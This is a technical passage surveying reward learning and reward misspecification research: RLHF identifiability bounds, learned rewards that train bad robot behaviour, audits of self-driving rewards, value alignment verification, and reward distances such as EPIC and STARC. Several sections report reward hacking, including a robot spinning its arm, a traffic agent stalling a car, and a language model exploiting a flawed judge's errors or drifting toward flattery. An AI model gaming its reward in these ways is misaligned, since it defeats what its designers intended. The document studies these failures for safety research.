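Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound that shows which combinations of weights the data determine. They build a matrix from the differences between the compared options:

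Σ = average of (Φ₁ − Φ₂)(Φ₁ − Φ₂)ᵀ

If the true reward is a weighted sum with *d* features, then after *n* comparisons the fitted weights ŵ satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where *C* is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks as comparisons accumulate. But the left-hand side measures error only along directions in which the compared options differed. Moving weight from breakages to noises leaves it unchanged, so the bound can hold perfectly while the two weights are badly wrong. If breakages and noises came apart in one pair out of a hundred, the designer would need roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to separate them.

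Feedback can also leave the weights undetermined when nobody sets this up deliberately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers how simulated drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency when they choose roads. The learned policies visited each road exactly as often as the original policies, but some of the learned weights differed from the original weights. The three values are correlated on these roads, so several sets of weights explain the same journeys.

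### Accurate rewards that train bad behaviour

The usual check on a learned reward is how well it predicts comparisons left out of training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that good predictions can be weak evidence that the reward is right. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. A program made the comparisons using a known reward, so human inconsistency played no part.

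| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones, so the training algorithm didn't cause the failures. For example, the feeding robot's reward should have decreased as the spoon got farther from the mouth. In most of the compared runs, the spoon approached from the front, so the signed difference in position predicted preferences almost as well as the distance did. The learned reward used the signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

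The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. But the arm spun far faster than any movement in the data, so the speed term outweighed everything else in the learned reward despite its small weight. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that had no effect on the true reward, performance improved greatly.

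Missing features did as much damage as irrelevant ones. With full information, a feeding robot trained on a learned reward succeeded 97% of the time. When the reward network had no information about the food, success fell to 4%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A robot that couldn't see the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward needed that information. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds that when something is missing, a learned reward can mix people's beliefs and constraints with their preferences. If a designer avoids a corridor because it is locked at night, and the log doesn't record locks, the program will infer that she dislikes the corridor.

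Mistaken answers also made the policies worse, often without lowering test accuracy. One reward with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. These rewards were neural networks, which can fail in more ways than a weighted sum of a few named features, but a weighted sum that included joint speed could still produce the spinning arm's mistake.

### When a wrong weight matters

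For the delivery robot, we can work out how much harm a wrong weight can do. Suppose the learned penalty is *b̂* instead of *b*, and the robot picks the run with the highest learned return. Then

regret ≤ |b̂ − b| × (difference in breakages between the best run and the chosen one)

because the chosen run is at least as good as the best one under *b̂*, and the two rewards disagree only about breakages. With *b̂* = 1.2, the error is 0.6 and the runs differ by at most two breakages, so the regret is at most 1.2, twice the actual figure of 0.6. The bound also explains the spinning arm, since even a tiny error in a weight can be costly if the agent can push the feature far enough.

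More capable agents can reach more extreme feature values. With *b̂* = 1.2, a robot too slow to deliver more than eight parcels picks B, as the designer wants. A faster robot can also achieve A and picks it instead. Its learned return rises from 7 to 7.6, while the intended return falls from 7 to 6.4.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested for this effect with nine wrong rewards in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Four were misweighted, meaning they included the right objectives but gave them the wrong relative importance. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in too few places. The researchers mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network and checked whether the true reward fell.

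The true reward fell for one of the four misweighted rewards, which penalised lane changes too little, and for four of the other five. It didn't fall when the penalty on acceleration, on health costs or on jerky movement in the Atari game was too small. This suggests that a wrong weight is less dangerous than a wrong feature, but there are only four misweighted cases, and two other results weaken the conclusion. Training longer on the misweighted Atari reward did eventually lower the true reward. And when one of the researchers labelled policies by comparing their true rewards, 16 of 22 trained on misweighted traffic rewards counted as "problematic". The categories also overlap, since one of the five other rewards ignored the political cost of pandemic restrictions, which amounts to giving that cost a weight of zero.

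In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent became capable enough. In one traffic simulation, the reward used average speed in place of average commuting time. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so the many cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because the stopped car's passengers never got anywhere. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem. The wrong and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases, so a positive correlation doesn't rule out such failures.

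### From low error to low regret

A low average error on the data doesn't guarantee low regret, because training searches for outputs with high learned reward, including those whose learned reward is too high. Zhu and colleagues prove this even when the true reward is a weighted sum and people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. They construct cases in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the program collects.

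Suppose that only one of a thousand comparisons involves a run in which the robot takes the service lift, and the designer answers that one wrongly. The fit then gives the lift a large positive weight. Accuracy on similar comparisons stays almost perfect, but the trained robot takes the lift at every opportunity. More comparisons won't help if none of them involve the lift.

Zhu and colleagues address this by being pessimistic about options that rarely appear in the data, much like the cautious planning in inverse reward design. The regret then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, but only if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. For example, a robot can't learn that the lift is a good idea if the lift hardly appears in its data.

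Regret is also small if the largest error, not just the average error, is small. If every run's learned return is within ε of the intended one, the robot can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best run by at most ε, so its regret is at most 2ε. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) uses a similar bound, based on the largest error over all the actions the policy might take. This condition is hard to verify because nobody can check every possible action.

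Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that uses average error but adds a term for coverage. They consider a language model trained on a cheap automatic judge, which people have corrected with a limited number of expert labels:

regret ≤ (β/2) × coverage × (variance of the judge's error on the labelled outputs)

Here β measures how strongly training optimises the reward, and the regret includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The coverage term is large if some output is much more likely after training than it was in the labelled sample. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a similar quantity and calls it an amplification factor. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) adds wrong labels and incomplete training as sources of loss.

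Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical language model that gives one bad answer in a thousand. Good answers are worth 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge scores good answers correctly and bad ones as +1. Because bad answers are so rare, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. But if β is 10, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model gives a bad answer 96% of the time.

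### Asking about the right runs

The most direct remedy is to compare runs in which the features don't move together. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues can do this easily, because they invent the feature totals that people compare. They also make each pair differ in at most two features, so it's clear what the person is trading off. The designer could compare a run with a silent breakage to one with a loud noise but no breakage, even if no robot has produced either. This only works for features on the list, though, so it wouldn't have made Tien and colleagues' reward account for food.

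Other methods learn from ties or explanations. If a designer calls two runs equally good when they differ only in noise, she has shown that the weight on noise should be zero. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties according to how much they reduce reliance on such irrelevant features. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people to explain their choices. In its robot experiments, ordinary methods soon stopped improving with more comparisons because the added comparisons reinforced the irrelevant features. The method that used explanations kept improving, and it still worked when 75% of the explanations were missing. Removing one irrelevant feature at a time is riskier. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers stop a language model's reward from favouring long answers, training may exploit a correlated feature instead,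 such as flattery or a confident tone.

A program can also keep all the weights that fit the designer's answers, as Shi and Knox's method does. For the delivery robot, these are the values of *b* from 1.5 to 2. B is the best of the original four runs for every value in that range, so the designer doesn't need to answer more questions about them. But if the robot learns to deliver 12 parcels with three breakages, the best run depends on whether *b* is below 1.67, so the designer needs to compare the new run with B before the robot goes to work.

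New feedback during training should help with trajectories that nobody anticipated, but it may not repair a reward that has already gone wrong. Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent failed when they collected all the comparisons in advance. Tien and colleagues started with a reward that had already gone wrong and added comparisons of ten new trajectories in each of 50 rounds, but the policy remained poor. They also tried penalising the agent for moving away from the training data, which made things worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty as well.

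Dandapanthula and colleagues instead use envelope sampling, which collects expert labels before the final training, on outputs that the trained model might produce under any reward close to the judge's. In their simple model, 100 different bad answers together appear once in a thousand times. Even with 71,000 labels on the original model's typical outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that the trained model will still give bad answers most of the time. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels give a 95% chance of finding and correcting all 100. The difference is this large partly because each label corrects only one answer, whereas a real judge could generalise from a few examples. In experiments on clinical notes and flattery, envelope sampling also reduced exploitation of the judge's errors, while labels on typical outputs didn't. The method assumes that the judge is already close to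 the experts' view, which the researchers acknowledge usually can't be verified.

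## Testing a reward's priorities on agreed cases, from 2020

A designer can find some mistakes in a reward without collecting feedback or training an agent. If everyone agrees that one run is better than another, she can calculate both returns and check that the better run's is higher. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, did this for other researchers' published rewards for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten described its reward and training set-up in full, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

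### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assume anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and under seven of those, the crash had the higher return.

One of the seven was the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car is entirely in the wrong lane, and 0.00002 if a collision damages the car completely, which is equal to the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that veers into the oncoming lane and crashes at the halfway point gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, and a parked car gets 0.

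An agent still has a reason not to crash, because finishing the route is worth 1,003 and a crash ends the drive with no further reward. This may be why such rewards can produce passable drivers in a simulator. The problem appears when the choice is between driving dangerously and not driving.

### Indifference points

The two rewards that passed this test could still tolerate far too much risk. To measure how much, Knox and colleagues add a third drive, which reaches its destination, and look for the chance of success *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good. This is the indifference point:

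G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

G is the return. Solving for *p* gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

A probability is hard to judge, so they convert it into a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) drives for every crash, and it also covers half a route before the crash itself. Therefore

km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

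In an example with a 1 km route, a crash has a return of −10, staying parked −5 and a successful drive 10. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return when the probability of success, *p*, is 5/20, or 0.25, which means one success for every three crashes. At that rate the car covers 0.83 km per collision, and under this reward any safer car should drive.

The table shows the calculation for the two rewards that passed the first test.

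| Task | Route | Crash | Parked | Success | p | Km per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.835 | 0.11 |
| Driving through a crowd | 40 m | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 0.962 | 1.02 |

(For the crowd task, the article prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward's formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the printed *p*.)

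Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Drivers aged 16 and 17 cover the fewest kilometres per collision of any age group, but they can legally drive. They can't legally drive drunk, which the researchers roughly estimate makes a collision 37 times as likely. American society's indifference point should therefore lie between the kilometres per collision of sober drivers that age and that of drunk ones.

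Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car.

The comparison is rough, but its problems could not plausibly account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which the researchers say nobody should judge by real-world standards. A kilometre of intersections or crowds is also more dangerous than an average kilometre, and police reports leave out minor bumps. The result depends on the time limit too, since a parked car loses reward until time runs out. When the car's view was blocked, the intersection researchers allowed 60 seconds instead of 20, which lowers the parked car's return to −3 and the indifference point to 0.05 km per collision.

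### Would a heavier penalty stop the car from driving?

The drunk teenager averages roughly 2,000 km per collision. To require driving at least that safe, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10, when reaching the other side earns 1. An agent might never learn to drive under such a reward. Early in training it crashes often, correctly learns that moving loses reward, and settles on staying still.

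Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection but think that defining the task is a separate problem from training the agent. An agent can cope with larger penalties as its driving improves, so a penalty lenient enough for a beginner will be too lenient later. The true reward should reflect the risk that people would accept on a real road, and it shouldn't change as the agent improves. To help a beginner, engineers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin training with a small weight on collisions and raise it step by step to its true value.

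Suppose an untrained delivery robot delivers two parcels per run and breaks three objects. With *b* = 1.8 its return is −3.4, so it would do better to stay in its depot. Lowering *b* to 0.5 raises the return to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to keep practising. Once it delivers seven parcels and breaks one object per run, its return is also positive at *b* = 1.8, and the engineer can restore the intended penalty. Knox and colleagues didn't test this kind of schedule on driving, and they list it as future work.

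### Indifference points for the delivery robot

A delivery robot that stays in its depot has a return of 0. Working has the same expected return if the robot delivers exactly *b* parcels, here 1.8, for each object it breaks. The designer can compare this exchange rate with her own judgment about when to take a robot out of service. If she would do so for a robot that breaks an object every 50 parcels, then 1.8 isn't her real exchange rate, even if her earlier comparisons implied it.

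Gambles can also distinguish between weights that the four original runs could not. Suppose the robot can either complete run B for certain, delivering seven parcels and breaking nothing, or take a faster route that delivers ten parcels but has a chance *q* of breaking two objects. The two options are equally good when 7 = 10 − 2*bq*, so *q* = 1.5/*b*.

| b | Highest acceptable chance of two breakages |
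|---|---|
| 1.2 | Any |
| 1.8 | 83% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 50 | 3% |

The robot chooses run B whether the value is 1.8, 3 or 50, but the largest risk the designer would accept on the faster route distinguishes between them.

### The other checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks, including comparing drives and finding indifference points. They treat failing any of the first five as a flaw and failing any of the last three as a warning.

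| Problem to look for | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Hints about how to drive, mixed with rewards for outcomes | 13 of 19 publications |
| Returns that contradict clear human agreement | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Too much tolerance of risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes that a trained agent exploits | One mild case |
| Missing features | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Two features that count the same outcome | No count |
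| Weights tuned by trial and error | All 8 papers whose authors explained their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The hints included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Potential shaping would let researchers give hints without changing the best policy. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used hints, but none of the eight separated them from the true reward or guaranteed that they left the best policy unchanged. A hint also caused the mild loophole, in which the racing car's reward kept it near the centre of the track and off the fastest line.

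To look for a loophole, a designer can take a bad run, edit it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and calculate the returns of the original and edited versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour.

A reward can also rate two options equally when people don't. Suppose a feature measures the fraction of the route that a car completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers off halfway, while another cancels half of its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. No weight on this feature can express that preference, so the designer has to change the feature.

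To set the weights, they suggest measuring every feature in money. Some of the prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, which lets analysts price a small reduction in the risk of death. Other prices would have to come from what people are willing to pay, and Baron's experiment with shoppers suggests that those could be unstable.

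Nearly all the checks also work on learned rewards, because they don't depend on where a reward came from. A reward that passes is right about the cases in the test, but the designer still has to decide how many cases are enough.

### How short a test can be

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, work out the smallest set of questions that would show whether a robot is aligned, meaning that its policy is optimal under the human's reward. They assume that the robot acts optimally under some reward of its own, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same features.

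They start from the set of all weights under which the human's best policy is optimal. Membership of this set isn't enough, because it includes the all-zero reward that Ng and Russell had to rule out. They therefore require the human's best actions to be strictly better than the others under the robot's weights *w′*:

w′·(Φₐ − Φ_b) > 0

Φₐ gives the expected feature totals if the robot takes a best action *a* and then follows the human's best policy. Φ_b gives the same for a worse action *b* (an action here, not the breakage penalty). Each such pair of actions in each state gives one condition. A robot whose weights satisfy all the conditions is aligned, and the tester doesn't need to work out its policy.

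Many of the conditions are usually redundant. Suppose the delivery robot's own reward gives *u* per parcel and subtracts *v* per breakage. The designer's best run is B, so the conditions are:

- B over A: 2*v* > 3*u*
- B over C: *u* > 0
- B over D: *v* > *u*

The last condition follows from the other two. If *v* is more than 1.5*u* and *u* is positive, *v* must also be more than *u*. A computer can check this with linear programming. It drops the last condition, finds the smallest value *v* − *u* could take under the others, and discards the condition if that value isn't negative. After the computer has checked each condition once in this way, the designer has a test with two questions, "B or A?" and "B or C?".

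A robot with *b* = 50 correctly passes this test, because it also chooses B. But alignment in this sense covers only one environment. If a blocked corridor rules out B, the designer wants A, which adds the condition 4*u* > 2*v*. Brown and colleagues suggest combining the conditions from every environment that matters. For the open hallway and the blocked corridor together, the two questions "B or A?" and "A or C?" are enough, and only robots with *b* between 1.5 and 2 pass.

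What a tester can prove depends on what she can ask the robot.

| What the tester can see | What she can prove | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Exact alignment | One |
| Rewards of single states | Exact alignment | At most one per feature |
| Expected returns from states and actions | Exact alignment | At most the number of features × (1 + the most states any action can lead to) |
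| Choices between trajectories | Exact alignment | As many as there are conditions left, if she can choose suitable trajectories |
| Actions only | Never exact alignment | No finite number is enough |

A robot's good behavior is weak evidence that its reward is right, because the robot can act well by luck. A robot that makes a serious mistake on one run in a hundred has a 61% chance of getting through 50 runs without one. When a learned reward has named features, the designer can read the weights directly, so the strongest test is also the easiest to run. She still has to know her own best policy or weights to write the conditions.

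### Verification in experiments

One of Brown and colleagues' test environments was a small island, where the human's reward was 50 for reaching the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each square of water. Two questions were enough to verify any robot. One checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water. The two inequalities these questions test can't establish that water is exactly 50 times as bad as an ordinary square, but verifying a robot on this island doesn't require that exact ratio.

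The researchers tried to detect misaligned robots in random grid worlds. Tests based on weights or on choices between trajectories made no errors. When the tester could see only actions, one method asked about every state where a wrong action would be much worse than the right one. It asked many redundant questions, and more of them as the grid grew, even though the reward was no more complicated. A second method, which chose informative trajectories, asked fewer questions and was nearly as accurate as the exact tests. A third method asked only about the states that produced the non-redundant conditions. It asked even fewer questions but passed more misaligned robots.

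In most applications the human can't write down her weights either. For this case, Brown and colleagues used the driving simulator from Sadigh and colleagues' work and turned a person's answers into a test:

1. A program asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and estimates her weights.
2. It removes repeated questions.
3. It removes questions where the estimated difference in return is below a tolerance ε, since a robot that is nearly right might fail them.
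4. It removes redundant questions by linear programming.

With a simulated person, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 original questions. The researchers counted a reward as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the result shows that six questions can replace a much longer test of the same kind. In a pilot with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy was at most 72%. About half of the rewards were aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The researchers judged whether each reward was aligned from one optimal trajectory, so some of those labels may have been wrong.

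Tests built from a person's answers can also be too strict, because people often compare two runs that a good robot would never choose. The delivery robot's designer said "D over C". A robot with *b* = 3 gets this comparison wrong, even though it correctly chooses B in the open hallway. That failure is a false alarm only if nobody ever blocks the corridor.

Brown and colleagues also consider a tester who can build any environment, and prove that two are enough to check a robot for every environment with the same states and reward. They rescale the rewards so that the worst state has 0 and the best has 1. In the test environments, the robot can either stay in its current state forever or take a gamble that sends it to the best or the worst state forever. The human is indifferent between these options when the chance of reaching the best state equals the current state's rescaled reward. Suppose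 that reward is 0.7 and the margin is 0.05. In one environment the gamble gives a 65% chance of the best state, so the robot should stay. In the other it gives 75%, so the robot should gamble. If the robot chooses correctly in every state, its own rescaled rewards are all within 0.05 of the human's.

With a discount factor of 0.9, this guarantees a regret of at most 1, where the highest possible return is 10. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. But the tester has to know her own reward for every state and see the robot's entire policy, which is rarely realistic except on a small grid.

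### EPIC, a distance between rewards

A pass/fail test doesn't measure how far a failed reward is from the right one. The difference between the raw reward values doesn't measure this either, because rescaling and potential shaping change the values but not the best behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that ignores such changes and is computed in two steps.

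The first step puts each reward into a standard form that removes any shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds an amount to the reward for reaching *s′*, it subtracts the same amount (after discounting) from the reward for every step that leaves *s′*, and taking the averages cancels the two. The last term removes any constant.

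The second step samples many steps from what Gleave and colleagues call a coverage distribution, calculates both standardised rewards for each, and finds their correlation ρ:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that always rise and fall together, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposites. It ignores scale because correlation does. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) summarises EPIC as invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

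Suppose that, after standardisation, parcels and breakages vary equally and independently across the sampled steps. Then the rewards with *b* = 1.2 and *b* = 3 are both 0.09 away from the intended one. But the first causes regret only in the open hallway, and the second only in the blocked corridor. The distance doesn't depend on where the robot is, so we can't use it to tell which error will matter.

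The distance depends on the sample. A reward that ignores breakages is 0.51 away from the intended one under the same assumption. If breakages are rare in the sample and have a hundredth of the variance of parcels, the distance falls to 0.09.

Gleave and colleagues use two rewards for a small grid with a cliff to illustrate the value of looking beyond one environment. When the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best route, so watching trained agents would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. But if the agent can slip, the best route under one reward takes a detour away from the cliff, while the best route under the other doesn't. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

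### What EPIC guarantees

For an agent that optimises R₂ instead of the correct reward R₁, Gleave and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R₁‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

‖R₁‖ is the typical size of the reward over the sampled steps. *K* measures how poorly the sample covers what the agents will do. If some step is 100 times as common in a trained agent's behaviour as in the sample, *K* is at least 100.

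The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose to guarantee much. Regret can never exceed 2√K · ‖R₁‖ / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 1/(8√K). This threshold is 0.125 with perfect coverage (*K* = 1) and 0.0125 with *K* = 100.

The distances were more useful in an experiment where a simulated agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the correct one using random movements, an expert's movements and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and measured the agents' return under the correct reward.

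| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned by inverse reinforcement learning | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

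For the learned rewards, a small distance went with good behaviour in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to get a misleadingly small distance. It matches the correct reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, which gives more reward than the goal. Random and expert movements hardly ever reach that spot, so Mirage gets a smaller distance than any learned reward on two of the three samples, although agents trained on it did very badly in both mazes. The third sample, the mixture, revealed the problem. The researchers recommend a sample that covers every plausible step, and they point out that any method treating the reward as a black box has the same weakness.

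EPIC gets its broad coverage by pairing states at random, so its averages include pairs that no real step connects, such as a robot moving directly from the lobby to the roof. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are inaccurate on such steps because the steps never occur in training. It proposes another distance, DARD, that takes the environment's actual transitions into account.

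### STARC and the role of the environment

EPIC also treats some rewards as different when they lead to the same behaviour. In the earlier example of the bumpy ramp, the penalty on breakages and the penalty on crossings give every policy the same expected return. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that cancel this difference as well as shaping and scale. A STARC distance takes three steps:

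1. Standardise each reward, for instance by replacing R(s, a, s′) with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′). S′ is the state that the action really leads to, and V is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.
2. Divide each standardised reward by its size.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds in both directions. If R₂ ranks one policy at least as high as another, switching to it can lose at most

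U × (highest return − lowest return) × distance

under R₁, where *U* is a constant for the environment. And there is always some such switch that loses at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property in this sense, because its bound grows with the size of the reward, and a reward can contain large numbers that make no difference to how policies compare.

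These guarantees hold for one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret for every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids the problem by using the environment's transition probabilities. The two ramp penalties have distance zero in the first building, but not in a building where the ramp breaks something half the time. A designer who expects her robot to move to another building should calculate the distance for that building as well.

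In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how size and distance were measured raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while another such change lowered EPIC's to 0.052.

Estimates are less reliable when the environment is continuous. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the correct reward with a shaped version. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90, because random sampling errors can only increase the estimate. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, and the other rewards fell in between in the expected order. A designer could have used the estimates to rank the rewards, but couldn't have told from 0.90 whether the shaped one was safe.

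### The missing correct reward

A designer can use EPIC and STARC to measure how far a learned reward is from the correct one only if she already has the correct one. Designers rarely have it outside benchmarks, and one who did could train the robot on it directly. The distances are therefore mainly useful to researchers, who can hide a known reward from a learning method, generate feedback from that reward, and measure how well the method recovers it.

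Gleave and colleagues suggest a way to use EPIC without a correct reward. Designers could learn several rewards with different methods or data and see which ones cluster, on the grounds that a large cluster is more likely to be right. But methods that learn from the same runs can make the same mistake. If every breakage in the data made a loud noise, several methods might split the penalty equally between breakages and noises, and their rewards would cluster tightly around the wrong weights.

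The crash test and the indifference points require much less from the designer, only a few judgements she is sure of. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient also works without a correct reward, because it compares the reward's ranking of runs with her own.

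## How people judge trajectories, from 2022

The crash test works because nobody disputes the answer. Most comparisons are less clear-cut, and a program that fits weights to them has to assume something about how people choose between runs. Most methods use the Bradley-Terry model and assume that only each run's total reward matters. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people also judge whether the agent made good decisions.

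### Rewards collected or chances missed

The difference matters most for segments, which are short pieces of a run like the clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Applied to segments, the Bradley-Terry model compares partial returns, meaning the rewards collected within each one:

P(1 over 2) = logistic(partial return₁ − partial return₂)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Knox and colleagues' alternative compares regret, here the return that the agent loses through poor choices during the segment:

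P(1 over 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

regret = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state *s*, and Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action *a* there and then acting as well as possible. A step adds regret only if a better action was available. When actions have predictable results, the sum simplifies to

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

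so the regret model also counts the situation in which the segment leaves the agent.

Suppose the delivery robot has six parcels left, and the designer watches two clips that start at the same moment. In one, the robot rushes to deliver a parcel and slides towards a vase it can no longer avoid. In the other, it brakes and hasn't delivered anything by the time the clip ends. Either way, it can still deliver all six parcels by the end of the shift.

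| Clip | Partial return | Best return afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing | 1 | 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Braking | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The designer prefers the rushing clip 73% of the time under the partial-return model, but only 14% under the regret model.

The two models agree on complete runs that start in the same place and have predictable results. Nothing is left to gain at the end, and V\*(start) cancels, so both give a 65% chance of preferring B to A. They can disagree when results depend on luck. Suppose the faster route, which delivers ten parcels, has a 90% chance of breaking two objects. That route averages 6.76, so run B is the better choice, but a robot that takes the faster route and gets lucky will deliver all ten parcels and break nothing. The partial-return model gives a 95% chance that the designer prefers the lucky run to B, and the regret model gives 44%.

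### A test with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, and each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned these values as sums of money and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who seemed inattentive or confused, the researchers were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

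| Model | Loss on new answers | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric average. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well, even though the researchers knew the reward participants were supposed to use.

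When the researchers used the answers to learn a reward, both models led to near-optimal driving with enough data, but the regret model needed less. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the partial-return model. Without that batch, the partial-return model led to worse driving than moving at random.

### Fitting the wrong model

Suppose the delivery robot's designer judges clips by regret, so she prefers braking to rushing 86% of the time, and a program fits the partial-return model to her answers. Neither clip shows a breakage, and their features differ only by one parcel, so the program assigns a parcel a value of −1.8, which turns her concern about the vase into a penalty on deliveries.

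A reward that can take any value at each step does better. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that the program then learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, the negative of each step's regret. If the approximation were exact, the best policies would stay the same, as Skalse and colleagues' analysis implies. Training would also be faster, because each step's reward would already include its long-term consequences.

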